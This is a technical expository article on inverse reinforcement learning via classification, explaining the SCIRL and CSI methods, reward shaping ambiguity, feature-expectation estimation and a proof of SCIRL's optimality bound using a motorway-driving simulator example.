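# Inverse reinforcement learning by classification: methods and optimality guarantees

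## Rewards, expert policies and classifiers: what the methods start from

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, high if the action furthers the task and low if it harms it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it two years later.

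Most early algorithms alternated between guessing a reward and finding the best behaviour for it, which is slow. In 2012 and 2013 Edouard Klein, Matthieu Geist, Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin proposed two methods that avoid this loop. Both rely on classification, the machine-learning task of predicting a label for an input. Here the input is a situation, and the label is the action the expert takes in it.

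### The driver's decision problem

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of a busy three-lane motorway, where the driver can steer left, steer right, accelerate, brake or hold speed. The simulator has 729 situations, which are the combinations of nine sideways positions for the driver's car, three sideways and nine lengthwise positions for the nearest other car, and three speeds.

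The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the 729 situations), a set of actions (the five controls), the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters for the decision. In the motorway tests in Klein's *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013), the driver earns 1 for travelling at top speed and loses 0.5 for leaving the road and 1 for a collision. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as one now.

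A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value $V^\pi_R(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a driver who starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi_R(s,a)$ is the same sum when the driver first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together, splitting the future into the next reward and everything after it:

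$$Q^\pi_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi_R(s'), \qquad V^\pi_R(s) = Q^\pi_R(s,\pi(s)).$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its value $V^*_R$ satisfies a similar equation, with a maximum in place of the policy's choice:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^*_R(s') \Big].$$

Each of these equations has exactly one solution for the value, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and so repeated substitution shrinks any error in a first guess. A driver can therefore act optimally by always taking the action with the highest optimal action value, which is called acting greedily. The driver only needs to compare the actions available now, because their values already account for the rest of the journey.

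Over a long drive, the expert spends a certain share of the time in each state. These shares form the expert's stationary distribution $\rho_E$, which one more step of expert driving leaves unchanged: $\rho_E^\top P_{\pi_E} = \rho_E^\top$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert policy and $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under a policy $\pi$. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin assume that every state can lead to every other, which guarantees that this distribution exists and is unique. Much of the reinforcement learning literature instead weights states by a "discounted occupancy", which counts the early steps of a drive more than the later ones. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025) point out in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the two distributions generally differ. They agree if, for example, the drive begins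 in a state drawn from $\rho_E$.

### Many rewards fit the same driver

In the inverse problem, the learner has a list of states and the action the expert took in each. The learner assumes that the expert pursues some true reward $R_E$. The learner never observes this reward and has to find a reward $\hat R$ under which the expert's policy is optimal or nearly so.

Infinitely many rewards make the expert's policy optimal. The extreme case is the zero reward. If every action in every state earns nothing, every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal, so careful driving is no better than swerving off the road. Finding a reward that makes the expert optimal is thus an ill-posed problem, as mathematicians call any problem with more than one solution.

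Some of the others are much harder to spot than the zero reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the ranking of policies as it was. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a larger family in 1999. Choose any function $f$ of the state, called a potential, and define

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, f(s') - f(s).$$

This is reward shaping, and it doesn't change which policies are optimal. Along any drive, the term $\gamma f(s')$ from one step cancels the $-f(s')$ from the next, which is discounted by an extra factor of $\gamma$. Only $-f(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and it is the same for every policy. In each state, all the action values shift by $-f(s)$, so their order stays the same.

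Suppose $f$ is 1 in the fast lane and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The shaped reward then adds 0.9 for entering the fast lane, subtracts 0.1 for each step the driver stays in it and subtracts 1 for leaving. A driver who enters and leaves on the next step gains 0.9 and then loses a discounted $0.9 \times 1$, for a net change of zero. Someone reading the shaped reward might conclude that the driver likes changing lanes, though the driver may care only about speed and safety. Belomestny and colleagues show that this ambiguity remains in a standard model of experts who vary their actions at random, where the reward is identifiable only up to shaping.

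Behaviour cloning is a simple alternative to looking for a reward. It learns the expert's policy directly, by supervised learning on pairs of states and actions (Cevher, 2025). Piot and colleagues argue that a reward describes the task more succinctly than a policy does and may remain valid when the environment changes. If the brakes wear out, for example, a driver following a copied policy still brakes at the old distance, while a driver who knows the reward can work out a new distance. Klein adds that a reward can guide behaviour in states that the expert never demonstrated. This matters in the motorway simulator, which has 3,645 combinations of state and action, while the longest demonstrations supply 400 transitions.

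Someone still has to solve a control problem to turn the reward into a policy that can drive the car. Whether the reward adapts to a changed car depends on which of the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour the method finds. The shaping formula contains the transition probabilities, so a reward shaped under the old brakes may favour different behaviour from the original reward once the brakes have changed.

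### Scores and action values

Most classifiers that choose among several labels work through a score function $q(s,a)$, a number for each pair of state and action. Training adjusts the scores so that the expert's action tends to come out on top in the demonstrated states. The classifier then picks the action with the highest score:

$$\pi_C(s) \in \arg\max_a q(s,a).$$

For many classifiers, the score is a weighted sum of features, $q(s,a) = w^\top \psi(s,a)$, where $\psi$ lists the features of the state-action pair and training finds the weights $w$. Klein names decision trees as an exception. The usual measure of a classifier's quality is the classification error $\varepsilon_C$, the probability that the classifier and the expert choose different actions in a state drawn from $\rho_E$.

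Imagine the driver closing on a slow lorry with the lane to the left free. A trained classifier might give steering left a score of 2.1, braking 1.4 and the other three actions negative scores, and so it steers left. An optimal driver reaches the decision by the same kind of rule, with action values in place of scores:

$$\pi_E(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^{\pi_E}_{R_E}(s,a).$$

*Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* presents SCIRL (structured classification for inverse reinforcement learning) and CSI as based on the same likeness. A classifier's score function resembles an action value, and its decision rule resembles a greedy policy. If the scores can be treated as action values, the Bellman equation links them to a reward. SCIRL uses this link before training, by building the expert's expected future into the classifier's features. CSI, which Klein, Piot and colleagues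 (2013) describe in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, uses it after training, when it fits a reward to the classifier's scores by regression.

Classifier scores resemble action values only loosely. A classifier only has to get the order right, so scores of 21 and 14 would work as well as 2.1 and 1.4, whereas the gap between two action values measures how much reward an agent loses by taking the worse action. Adding the same number to all five scores in a state also leaves the decision unchanged. Shaping can shift action values in the same way, so we cannot tell from a classifier's scores which of the equivalent rewards the expert had in mind.

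### Why the earlier methods were expensive

Klein finds that most of the earlier algorithms follow the same loop, including an influential one that Pieter Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward and computes the optimal policy for it. It then estimates that policy's feature expectation, the expected discounted sum of the features that make up the reward (on the motorway these might be time at top speed, collisions and departures from the road). It compares the result with the expert's feature expectation, adjusts the reward to narrow the gap and repeats the process with the new reward.

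The second step is the most demanding because it requires finding an optimal policy, which is the whole problem of reinforcement learning. The loop does this at every pass, for a reward that it then discards. Each solution needs a model of the environment, a simulator, or a large amount of data about actions that the expert would not take. Klein and colleagues ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the motorway task for comparison, using 70 iterations, each with its own control problem.

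An experiment in Klein's thesis separates this difficulty from that of estimating feature expectations. The task was to keep a simulated pendulum upright. Two versions of the loop computed their policies from data gathered by acting at random. One also estimated its feature expectations from those data, while the other obtained them almost exactly from a simulator. Over 100 repetitions, the more accurate feature expectations brought no visible gain at any amount of data, which suggests that solving the control problem was the bottleneck. This is one toy problem, but the result is what one would expect from the structure of the loop.

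By 2012 a few methods already avoided repeatedly solving a control problem, including some for a special class of decision processes with a convenient mathematical form, but the older approach is still common. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu write that algorithms in the field often compute an approximately optimal policy for a hypothesised reward and then match it to the demonstrations. SCIRL and CSI find a reward without computing an optimal policy, so a control problem has to be solved only afterwards, if someone wants to act on that reward.

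### Two losses

There are two natural ways to measure how good a learned reward is, and much of what the theorems guarantee depends on which one they use.

The expert's loss under the learned reward takes $\hat R$ as the standard and asks how far the expert falls short of the best possible value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[\,V^{*}_{\hat R}(s) - V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R}(s)\,\big].$$

The learner's loss under the true reward takes $R_E$ as the standard. It asks how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$, which is optimal for $\hat R$, falls short of the expert:

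$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[\,V^{\pi_E}_{R_E}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}_{R_E}(s)\,\big].$$

The learner's loss is the measure that matters to a passenger. Klein makes the same point, and prefers it to the classification error because it does not penalise harmless disagreement. If overtaking now and overtaking a second later are equally good, a learner that chooses differently from the expert loses nothing. The loss can be negative if the expert is imperfect and the learner does better. But we can compute it only in test problems, because it requires the true reward, which is what inverse reinforcement learning tries to find.

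One can estimate the expert's loss under the learned reward $\hat R$, because $\hat R$ is known. But a zero reward makes this loss exactly zero and does nothing to stop the learner from driving into the barrier. Very small rewards have a similar effect, so the loss is meaningful only relative to the size of the reward. The theorems for SCIRL and CSI both bound this loss. A later section covers what these bounds imply for the learner's behaviour.

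Klein and colleagues argue that SCIRL is unlikely to learn a zero reward because it trains a classifier to make few errors. The reward and the classifier share the same weights, so a zero reward would give every action a score of zero. The classifier would then have to choose at random and, with five actions, would disagree with the expert four times in five. However, a classifier that matches the expert well can still correspond to many different non-zero rewards.

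### The concentration coefficient

Classification error is averaged over the states that the expert visits, but the optimal policy for the learned reward may visit different ones. An error in a state that the expert rarely visits barely changes this average, but it could greatly affect a policy that visits that state often. The bounds therefore multiply some or all of the supervised errors by the concentration coefficient, which measures how much more often other policies can visit a state than the expert does.

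SCIRL's theorem uses a worst case. Start in a state drawn from $\rho_E$, let any policy at all choose the first action, any other policy the second, and so on for $t$ steps. Then find the state whose probability has grown most in comparison with the expert's share of time there:

$$c(t) = \max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t,\,s} \frac{(\rho_E^\top P_{\pi_1}\cdots P_{\pi_t})(s)}{\rho_E(s)}, \qquad C_f = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(t).$$

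The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of these ratios. CSI's theorem follows a single policy $\pi$ for all the steps:

$$C_\pi = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \max_s \frac{(\rho_E^\top P_\pi^{\,t})(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

Both $C_\pi$ and $C_f$ are at least 1. $C_\pi$ equals 1 for the expert's own policy, since following that policy leaves $\rho_E$ unchanged, and Klein notes that it stays near 1 for a policy that resembles the expert's. $C_f$ is never smaller than $C_\pi$, because its maximum includes the case in which one policy makes every choice. Piot and colleagues restate the SCIRL bound with $C_\pi$ in place of $C_f$, where $\pi$ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. The original proof supports this change because it only has to control the future visits of that policy. However, one must know the learned reward before computing the coefficient.

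These coefficients can be very large. Suppose the expert spends one step in a thousand on the hard shoulder, treated here as a single state, and another policy goes there immediately from any state and stays. From the first step onward the ratio is 1,000, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the coefficient is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1000$, or about 900. Multiplying a supervised error of one per cent by 900 gives a very loose bound. If the expert never drives on the hard shoulder, the denominator is zero, both coefficients are infinite for any comparison that includes such a policy, and the bound is vacuous. The assumption that expert driving can lead from every state to every other rules out a zero denominator in a finite problem, because every state then has a positive share of the expert's time. But the assumption sets no useful lower limit on that share, which is smallest for dangerous states because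 a skilled driver avoids them.

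## Structured classification: building the expert's future into the classifier

An ordinary classifier scores the motorway car's five controls without information about where each one leads. SCIRL, which Klein and colleagues presented in 2012, gives the classifier a description of the future for each action in a demonstrated state, assuming the driver takes that action once and then drives like the expert. Training finds weights for the parts of this description, and the same weights define a reward.

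### A linear reward gives a linear action value

The user of SCIRL first chooses $p$ reward features, $\phi(s) = (\phi_1(s),\dots,\phi_p(s))$. Each weight vector $\theta$ then gives a reward

$$R_\theta(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s).$$

In the motorway simulator, three features could record whether the car is at top speed, in a collision or off the road. The true reward would then have weights of 1, −1 and −0.5, respectively.

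These rewards depend only on the state. Klein prefers rewards that also depend on the action, because state-only rewards cannot explain some behaviour. For example, in a problem with two states where the agent can either stay or switch, no state-only reward makes constant switching the only optimal policy. If one state has a higher reward, the agent should stay there, and if both have the same reward, every policy is optimal. The 2012 paper nevertheless uses state features, and allowing for actions changes only one constant in its theorem.

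The expert's feature expectation is the expected discounted sum of the features after a first action $a$ in state $s$, with the expert driving from then on:

$$\mu^{E}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi(S_t)\,\Big|\,S_0=s,\ A_0=a,\ \pi_E\Big].$$

The expert's action value under $R_\theta$ is the same kind of sum, with rewards in place of features. The weights are fixed numbers, so they can move outside the sum and the expectation:

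$$Q^{\pi_E}_{R_\theta}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\theta^\top\phi(S_t)\Big] = \theta^\top \mu^{E}(s,a).$$

If the reward is linear in $\phi$, the expert's action value is therefore linear in $\mu^E$, with the same weights. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes SCIRL's score function as the expert's action value. More exactly, it is the expert's action value under the candidate reward $R_\theta$, for any $\theta$, and the true reward is not used to compute it.

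Researchers now usually call feature expectations "successor features". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as the part of the action value that depends on the dynamics, while the weight vector represents the task. Most work on successor features uses known weights to compute action values, whereas SCIRL infers the weights from which action has the highest value.

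Consider again the driver closing on a slow lorry, with the left lane free and the hard shoulder to the right. Suppose the car is already at top speed, so accelerating is the same as holding speed, and the feature expectations are as follows.

| First action | Steps at top speed | Collisions | Steps off the road | Score with weights 1, −1, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 7.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.30 |
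| Hold speed | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Brake | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.10 |
| Steer right | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.25 |

The expert steers left. For left to beat braking, the weight on speed must be positive. For left to beat holding speed, the penalty for a collision must exceed two thirds of the reward for a step at top speed, because the driver gives up 0.6 steps at top speed to avoid 0.9 collisions. For left to beat steering right, the penalty for a step off the road must exceed four ninths of that reward. One observed action thus gives three inequalities on the reward, and each further state adds more. The true weights satisfy all of them, but so do many others.

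### The procedure

SCIRL has four steps:

1. Choose the reward features $\phi$.
2. Estimate the expert's feature expectation $\hat\mu^E(s_i,a)$ for every action $a$ in each of the $N$ demonstrated states $s_i$.
3. Train a classifier on the pairs $(s_i,\pi_E(s_i))$ with the score function $q(s,a) = \theta^\top\hat\mu^E(s,a)$, which produces a weight vector $\theta_c$.
4. Return the reward $\hat R(s) = \theta_c^\top\phi(s)$.

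The last step needs only the weights, so the user can then discard the estimated feature expectations.

To see why this should work, suppose the estimates are exact and the expert's action gets the highest score in every state. The scores are the expert's action values under $\hat R$, so the expert cannot gain by changing its action in any one state. By the Bellman optimality equation, the expert's policy is therefore optimal under $\hat R$.

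In their motorway tests, Klein and colleagues gave each of the 729 situations its own reward feature. A feature expectation then lists the expected discounted visits to each situation, which add up to 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. They gave the ordinary classifier the same features, copied once for each action. Each of its 3,645 weights affects one action in one situation, so a demonstration in one situation teaches it nothing about the others. SCIRL has 729 weights, one for each situation, and each weight enters the score of any action that could lead to that situation. What SCIRL learns about one situation therefore carries over to every situation from which the car could reach it.

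The third step can use any classifier with a linear score function. Klein and colleagues mention multi-class support vector machines, and in their tests they use a large-margin classifier, which is trained to score the expert's action above the others by a set amount. Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich had already used this kind of classifier to learn rewards in 2006, but in their method the inputs are whole decision problems and the labels are optimal policies, so training requires solving many control problems. SCIRL avoids this by using states as inputs and actions as labels.

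### Estimating the feature expectations

The $i$-th component of $\mu^E$ is the expert's action value when the reward is $\phi_i$, so any method for evaluating a fixed policy can estimate it. Evaluating a policy is much easier than finding an optimal one, and SCIRL has to do it only for the expert's policy.

If the transition probabilities are known, a formula gives the exact answer. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row of features for each state, and $P_a$ the table of transition probabilities when the driver takes action $a$ everywhere. Then

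$$\mu^E_a = \Phi + \gamma P_a (I - \gamma P_{\pi_E})^{-1}\Phi,$$

where the rows of $\mu^E_a$ are the vectors $\mu^E(s,a)$. The inverse adds up the discounted future under the expert, and $P_a$ puts the one free action in front of it. Inverting the matrix is the expensive part, at a cost that grows with the cube of the number of states, but one inversion serves all features and all actions. For 729 states this is a small computation.

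Without a model, one can learn from recorded transitions. Klein, Geist and Pietquin introduced a method for this in 2011, in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*. They called it LSTD-μ, after the least-squares temporal-difference method for estimating values. It approximates the feature expectation as $\hat\mu^E(s,a) = \Xi^\top\psi(s,a)$, where $\psi$ lists $d$ basis functions and $\Xi$ is a matrix of coefficients. The starting point is the Bellman equation for features:

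$$\mu^E(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu^E(s',\pi_E(s'))\big].$$

Each recorded transition $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ gives a noisy version of this equation. Stack the vectors $\psi(s_i,a_i)$ as the rows of a matrix $\Psi$, the vectors $\psi(s_i',\pi_E(s_i'))$ as the rows of $\Psi'$, and the vectors $\phi(s_i)$ as the rows of $\tilde\Phi$. LSTD-μ chooses $\Xi$ so that what is left over in the equations has no correlation with the basis functions, which means $\Psi^\top(\Psi\Xi - \gamma\Psi'\Xi - \tilde\Phi) = 0$. Solving for $\Xi$ gives

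$$\Xi = \big(\Psi^\top(\Psi-\gamma\Psi')\big)^{-1}\Psi^\top\tilde\Phi.$$

The matrix to invert is now only $d$ by $d$, and one inversion is again enough for all the reward features. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a variant that fits a matrix $\hat M$ to predict the next step's features from the current ones, by regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It then computes $(I-\gamma\hat M)^{-1}\phi(s,a)$. If $\psi$ and $\phi$ are the same features and there is no penalty, this estimate is the same as LSTD-μ's.

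LSTD-μ can use data from another driver, but the recorded actions need to vary, since a transition under braking contains no information about steering. Klein and colleagues suggest having the expert drive with occasional random actions, though their ideal is a dataset with states drawn from $\rho_E$ and all actions equally frequent. The method also needs the expert's action in each next state $s_i'$, so someone may have to ask the expert about states the expert would have avoided.

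Klein adapts an error bound by Alessandro Lazaric, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Rémi Munos to LSTD-μ. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error among the $p$ components is at most the unavoidable error from the basis functions plus a term of order $\sqrt{d\ln(dp/\delta)/N}$, where $N$ is here the number of recorded transitions. Adding reward features therefore raises this term only slightly, because $p$ appears only inside the logarithm. But the version of the bound that covers new states assumes the data come from the policy under evaluation, in its long-run regime. Such data contain only the expert's actions, but SCIRL also needs good estimates for other actions.

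A third option is to simulate each action from each demonstrated state, follow the expert policy from then on, and add up the discounted features. Averaging $K$ rollouts for each state-action pair takes $K \cdot N \cdot |A|$ rollouts, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 400 states, five actions and ten repetitions, this comes to 20,000 rollouts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each can stop after 44 steps, when later features count for less than one per cent. This cut-off is the only source of bias if the simulator is faithful, and the variance is proportional to $1/K$. However, the simulator must be able to start from any chosen state, and the expert policy must be available as a program. On a real car, some rollouts would require steering towards the barrier before the expert takes over.

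The accuracy of these estimates matters more for SCIRL than it did in Klein's pendulum experiment, where the control problem was the bottleneck. SCIRL removes that problem from the search for a reward, so estimation error is one of only two kinds of error left. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abdeslam Boularias and Brahim Chaib-draa assumed known dynamics and found that the quality of the learned policies was highly sensitive to errors in the expert's estimated feature counts.

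When the only data are the expert's trajectories, none of the three methods can estimate the actions the expert didn't take, so Klein and colleagues use a heuristic that their theorem doesn't cover.

### The theorem

The theorem bounds the expert's loss under the learned reward. Besides the classification error $\varepsilon_C$ and the concentration coefficient $C_f$, it needs a measure of the estimation error. The error in the score of one action is

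$$\varepsilon_Q(s,a) = \theta_c^\top\big(\hat\mu^E(s,a)-\mu^E(s,a)\big),$$

and the theorem uses the average spread of this error across actions:

$$\bar\varepsilon_Q = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[\max_a \varepsilon_Q(s,a) - \min_a \varepsilon_Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The spread is the right quantity because an error that raises all the scores in a state by the same amount doesn't affect which action wins. The theorem of Klein and colleagues is then

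$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_{\hat R}(s)-V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R}(s)\big] \le \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar\varepsilon_Q + \varepsilon_C\,\frac{2\gamma\,\|\hat R\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\|\hat R\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the learned reward in any state.

### The proof

All values in the proof refer to the learned reward, so write $V^E$ and $Q^E$ for the expert's value and action value, $V^*$ for the optimal value and $\pi^*$ for an optimal policy. Two operators shorten the Bellman equations:

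$$(T^\pi V)(s) = \hat R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,\pi(s))V(s'), \qquad (T^*V)(s) = \max_a\Big[\hat R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

The central quantity is the Bellman residual of the expert's value, $b = T^*V^E - V^E$. In state $s$ it equals $\max_a Q^E(s,a) - V^E(s)$, the most the expert could gain by changing one action there and then acting as usual. It is never negative, because keeping the usual action is an option.

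The first half of the proof bounds the expert's total loss by these one-step gains. Because $V^* = T^{\pi^*}V^*$, adding and subtracting two terms gives

$$V^*-V^E = \big(T^{\pi^*}V^*-T^{\pi^*}V^E\big)+\big(T^{\pi^*}V^E-T^*V^E\big)+\big(T^*V^E-V^E\big).$$

In the first bracket the rewards cancel, which leaves $\gamma P_{\pi^*}(V^*-V^E)$. The second is at most zero, because $T^*$ takes the best action and $T^{\pi^*}$ may not. The third is $b$. Hence

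$$V^*-V^E \le \gamma P_{\pi^*}(V^*-V^E)+b.$$

Substituting this inequality into its own right-hand side again and again produces

$$V^*-V^E \le \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t P_{\pi^*}^{\,t}\,b = (I-\gamma P_{\pi^*})^{-1}b.$$

The expert's loss is at most the discounted sum of the one-step gains along the optimal policy's path. The paper derives this bound in one step with a lemma from Munos (2007), *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, which allows multiplying both sides of an inequality by an inverse matrix with no negative entries.

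That route may differ from the expert's, and this is where the concentration coefficient comes in. Starting from $\rho_E$, the optimal policy reaches any state after $t$ steps with at most $c(t)$ times the expert's share of time there. Since $b$ is nowhere negative, averaging over $\rho_E$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[V^*-V^E] \le \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(t)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[b] = \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[b].$$

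The second half bounds the average residual, and does so by inserting the classifier's policy $\pi_C$:

$$b = \underbrace{T^*V^E-T^{\pi_C}V^E}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{T^{\pi_C}V^E-V^E}_{\text{misclassification}}.$$

The estimation part compares the truly best action with the classifier's choice. The classifier picks the highest estimated score, and the estimated score is $Q^E+\varepsilon_Q$. So for every action $a$,

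$$Q^E(s,a) \le Q^E(s,\pi_C(s))+\varepsilon_Q(s,\pi_C(s))-\varepsilon_Q(s,a).$$

The two error terms together cannot exceed the spread of the error in that state. When we take the best $a$ and average over the expert's states, the estimation part contributes at most $\bar\varepsilon_Q$.

The misclassification part is zero wherever classifier and expert agree. Where they disagree, both collect the same reward $\hat R(s)$ in the present state and then move on with different probabilities, so the difference is

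$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,\pi_C(s))-p(s'|s,\pi_E(s))\big]V^E(s').$$

Every value is at most $\|\hat R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the difference is at most $2\gamma\|\hat R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Disagreements occur with probability $\varepsilon_C$, which gives the second term in the theorem and completes the proof.

If the reward depends on the action as well as the state, the immediate rewards no longer cancel. They can contribute up to $2\|\hat R\|_\infty$, which raises the constant from $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to $2/(1-\gamma)$. Klein's thesis defines rewards on states and actions but keeps the smaller constant, which this step of the proof justifies only when rewards depend on the state alone.

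### How much the bound demands

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies the classification error twice, once because a wrong choice can affect the whole future and once because the expert can face such choices at every step. At $\gamma=0.9$, with perfect estimates and the smallest possible concentration coefficient of 1, the bound equals $180\,\varepsilon_C\|\hat R\|_\infty$. The loss can never exceed $2\|\hat R\|_\infty/(1-\gamma) = 20\|\hat R\|_\infty$, so the theorem improves on this limit only if the classifier errs in fewer than one state in nine. In general the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma C_f)$. With a coefficient of 1, it falls to about one per cent at $\gamma=0.99$. With a coefficient of 900, as in the hard-shoulder example, it is one state in 8,100 even at $\gamma=0.9$.

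The coefficient can be small even when the problem is large. Munos considers a chain of states in which the agent moves left or right and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. If the reference distribution is uniform, the coefficient is at most $1+0.9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or about 9 at $\gamma=0.9$, however long the chain is. By contrast, if some policy moves the agent to the same state from every state, the coefficient is close to the number of states. An expert with a definite goal rarely spends equal time in every state, so the uniform case is favourable.

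A worst-case ratio may also be too pessimistic. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) showed that, for approximate versions of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, the loss depends on an average of the squared ratio between two state distributions, where earlier results had used its maximum. A similar refinement of SCIRL's theorem would help when the ratio is very large in a few states and the errors are in other states. It would not help in the hard-shoulder example if the error is on the hard shoulder, because the error there does become about 900 times as important.

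Klein considers $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ the hardest term to control. In the lorry example, suppose the estimate for holding speed includes 2.0 collisions instead of the correct 1.0. With weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, steering left then has the highest estimated score, 7.35 against 7.00 for holding speed, and the classifier agrees with the expert. With the correct figure, holding speed would score 7.50. The expert's choice is therefore 0.15 worse than holding speed under the learned reward, although the classification error in this state is zero. The theorem allows for a difference of 0.5, the size of the error in the score for holding speed.

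*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related bound for agents that act on a new reward without further training. The bound on their shortfall from the best policy depends on the error in their successor features. It has no counterpart to the classification error because the agents are given the reward.

Klein and colleagues point out that training uses the estimates only for the $N|A|$ pairs of a demonstrated state and an action, and they expect good estimates on those pairs to be enough. The proof partly supports this, because it does not depend on how the weights were obtained. It therefore holds for any weight vector and any choice of $\hat\mu^E$, including the exact feature expectations. With the exact ones, $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ vanishes and $\varepsilon_C$ becomes the rate at which the learned weights,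 applied to correct feature expectations, disagree with the expert. Poor estimates then do harm only by leading the classifier to bad weights. But measuring this disagreement rate requires the exact feature expectations.

In either form, $\varepsilon_C$ is an error rate over all the states the expert visits, and a low error on the training sample does not guarantee a low $\varepsilon_C$. The usual theory of classification provides this guarantee for independent samples from $\rho_E$. Successive states on a drive are not independent, but Klein and colleagues note that a single trajectory soon resembles an independent sample if the expert's driving moves quickly through the whole range of states.

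### When both errors are zero

If $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ and $\varepsilon_C$ are both zero, the theorem makes the expert's loss zero, so the expert is optimal for the learned reward. Klein and colleagues go further and state as a corollary that, with exact feature expectations and a perfect classifier, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. This stronger claim doesn't follow from the inequality alone. It needs a strict winner in every state:

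$$\theta_c^\top\mu^E(s,\pi_E(s)) > \theta_c^\top\mu^E(s,a)\quad\text{for every } a\ne\pi_E(s).$$

Ties must be ruled out because, under the zero reward, a classifier that breaks every tie in the expert's favour has no classification error, yet every policy is optimal. The expert is optimal, so the expert's action values are the optimal action values. Any optimal policy must pick an action with the highest optimal action value, and without ties only the expert's action qualifies in each state. Klein's proof in the thesis makes the same assumption implicitly by treating the highest-scoring action as unique.

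The true reward fails the strict-winner condition when the expert's action ties with another for best. Suppose that overtaking now and overtaking a second later are equally good under the true reward, and the expert always overtakes at once. A learned reward that meets the condition must rate waiting as worse, which adds a preference the expert never had.

### What the features allow

The classifier can only score actions with weighted sums of $\hat\mu^E$, so its lowest attainable error depends on the reward features and the quality of the estimates, and may not be near zero. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expert is optimal for it and the estimates are exact, then the true weights give the expert's action the highest score in every state, possibly tied with other actions. Without these conditions, such weights may not exist. If top speed were the only feature in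 the lorry example, a positive weight would favour holding speed and a negative weight would favour braking, so no weight would give steering left the highest score.

Estimation errors can have the same effect. Suppose the data contain no collisions, and the estimate for holding speed is 0.1 collisions, the same as for the other actions. Holding speed then seems to differ from steering left only in being faster. The weight on speed would have to be positive to explain why the expert doesn't brake and negative to explain why the expert doesn't hold speed, so no weights fit. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and expect no practical problem as long as the features are good and the estimation error is small.

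It also bears on their answer to the zero-reward objection. The theorem cannot exclude a zero reward, because both sides of the bound are then zero. Klein and colleagues rely instead on the classifier, which would have to guess if the reward were zero. They call the resulting error of $(|A|-1)/|A|$ the worst possible, though a classifier can do worse than random guessing. Their reasoning also covers constant rewards and any reward that shaping can turn into zero, since these too give every action in a state the same score. A classifier that clearly beats guessing therefore rules out all of these rewards.

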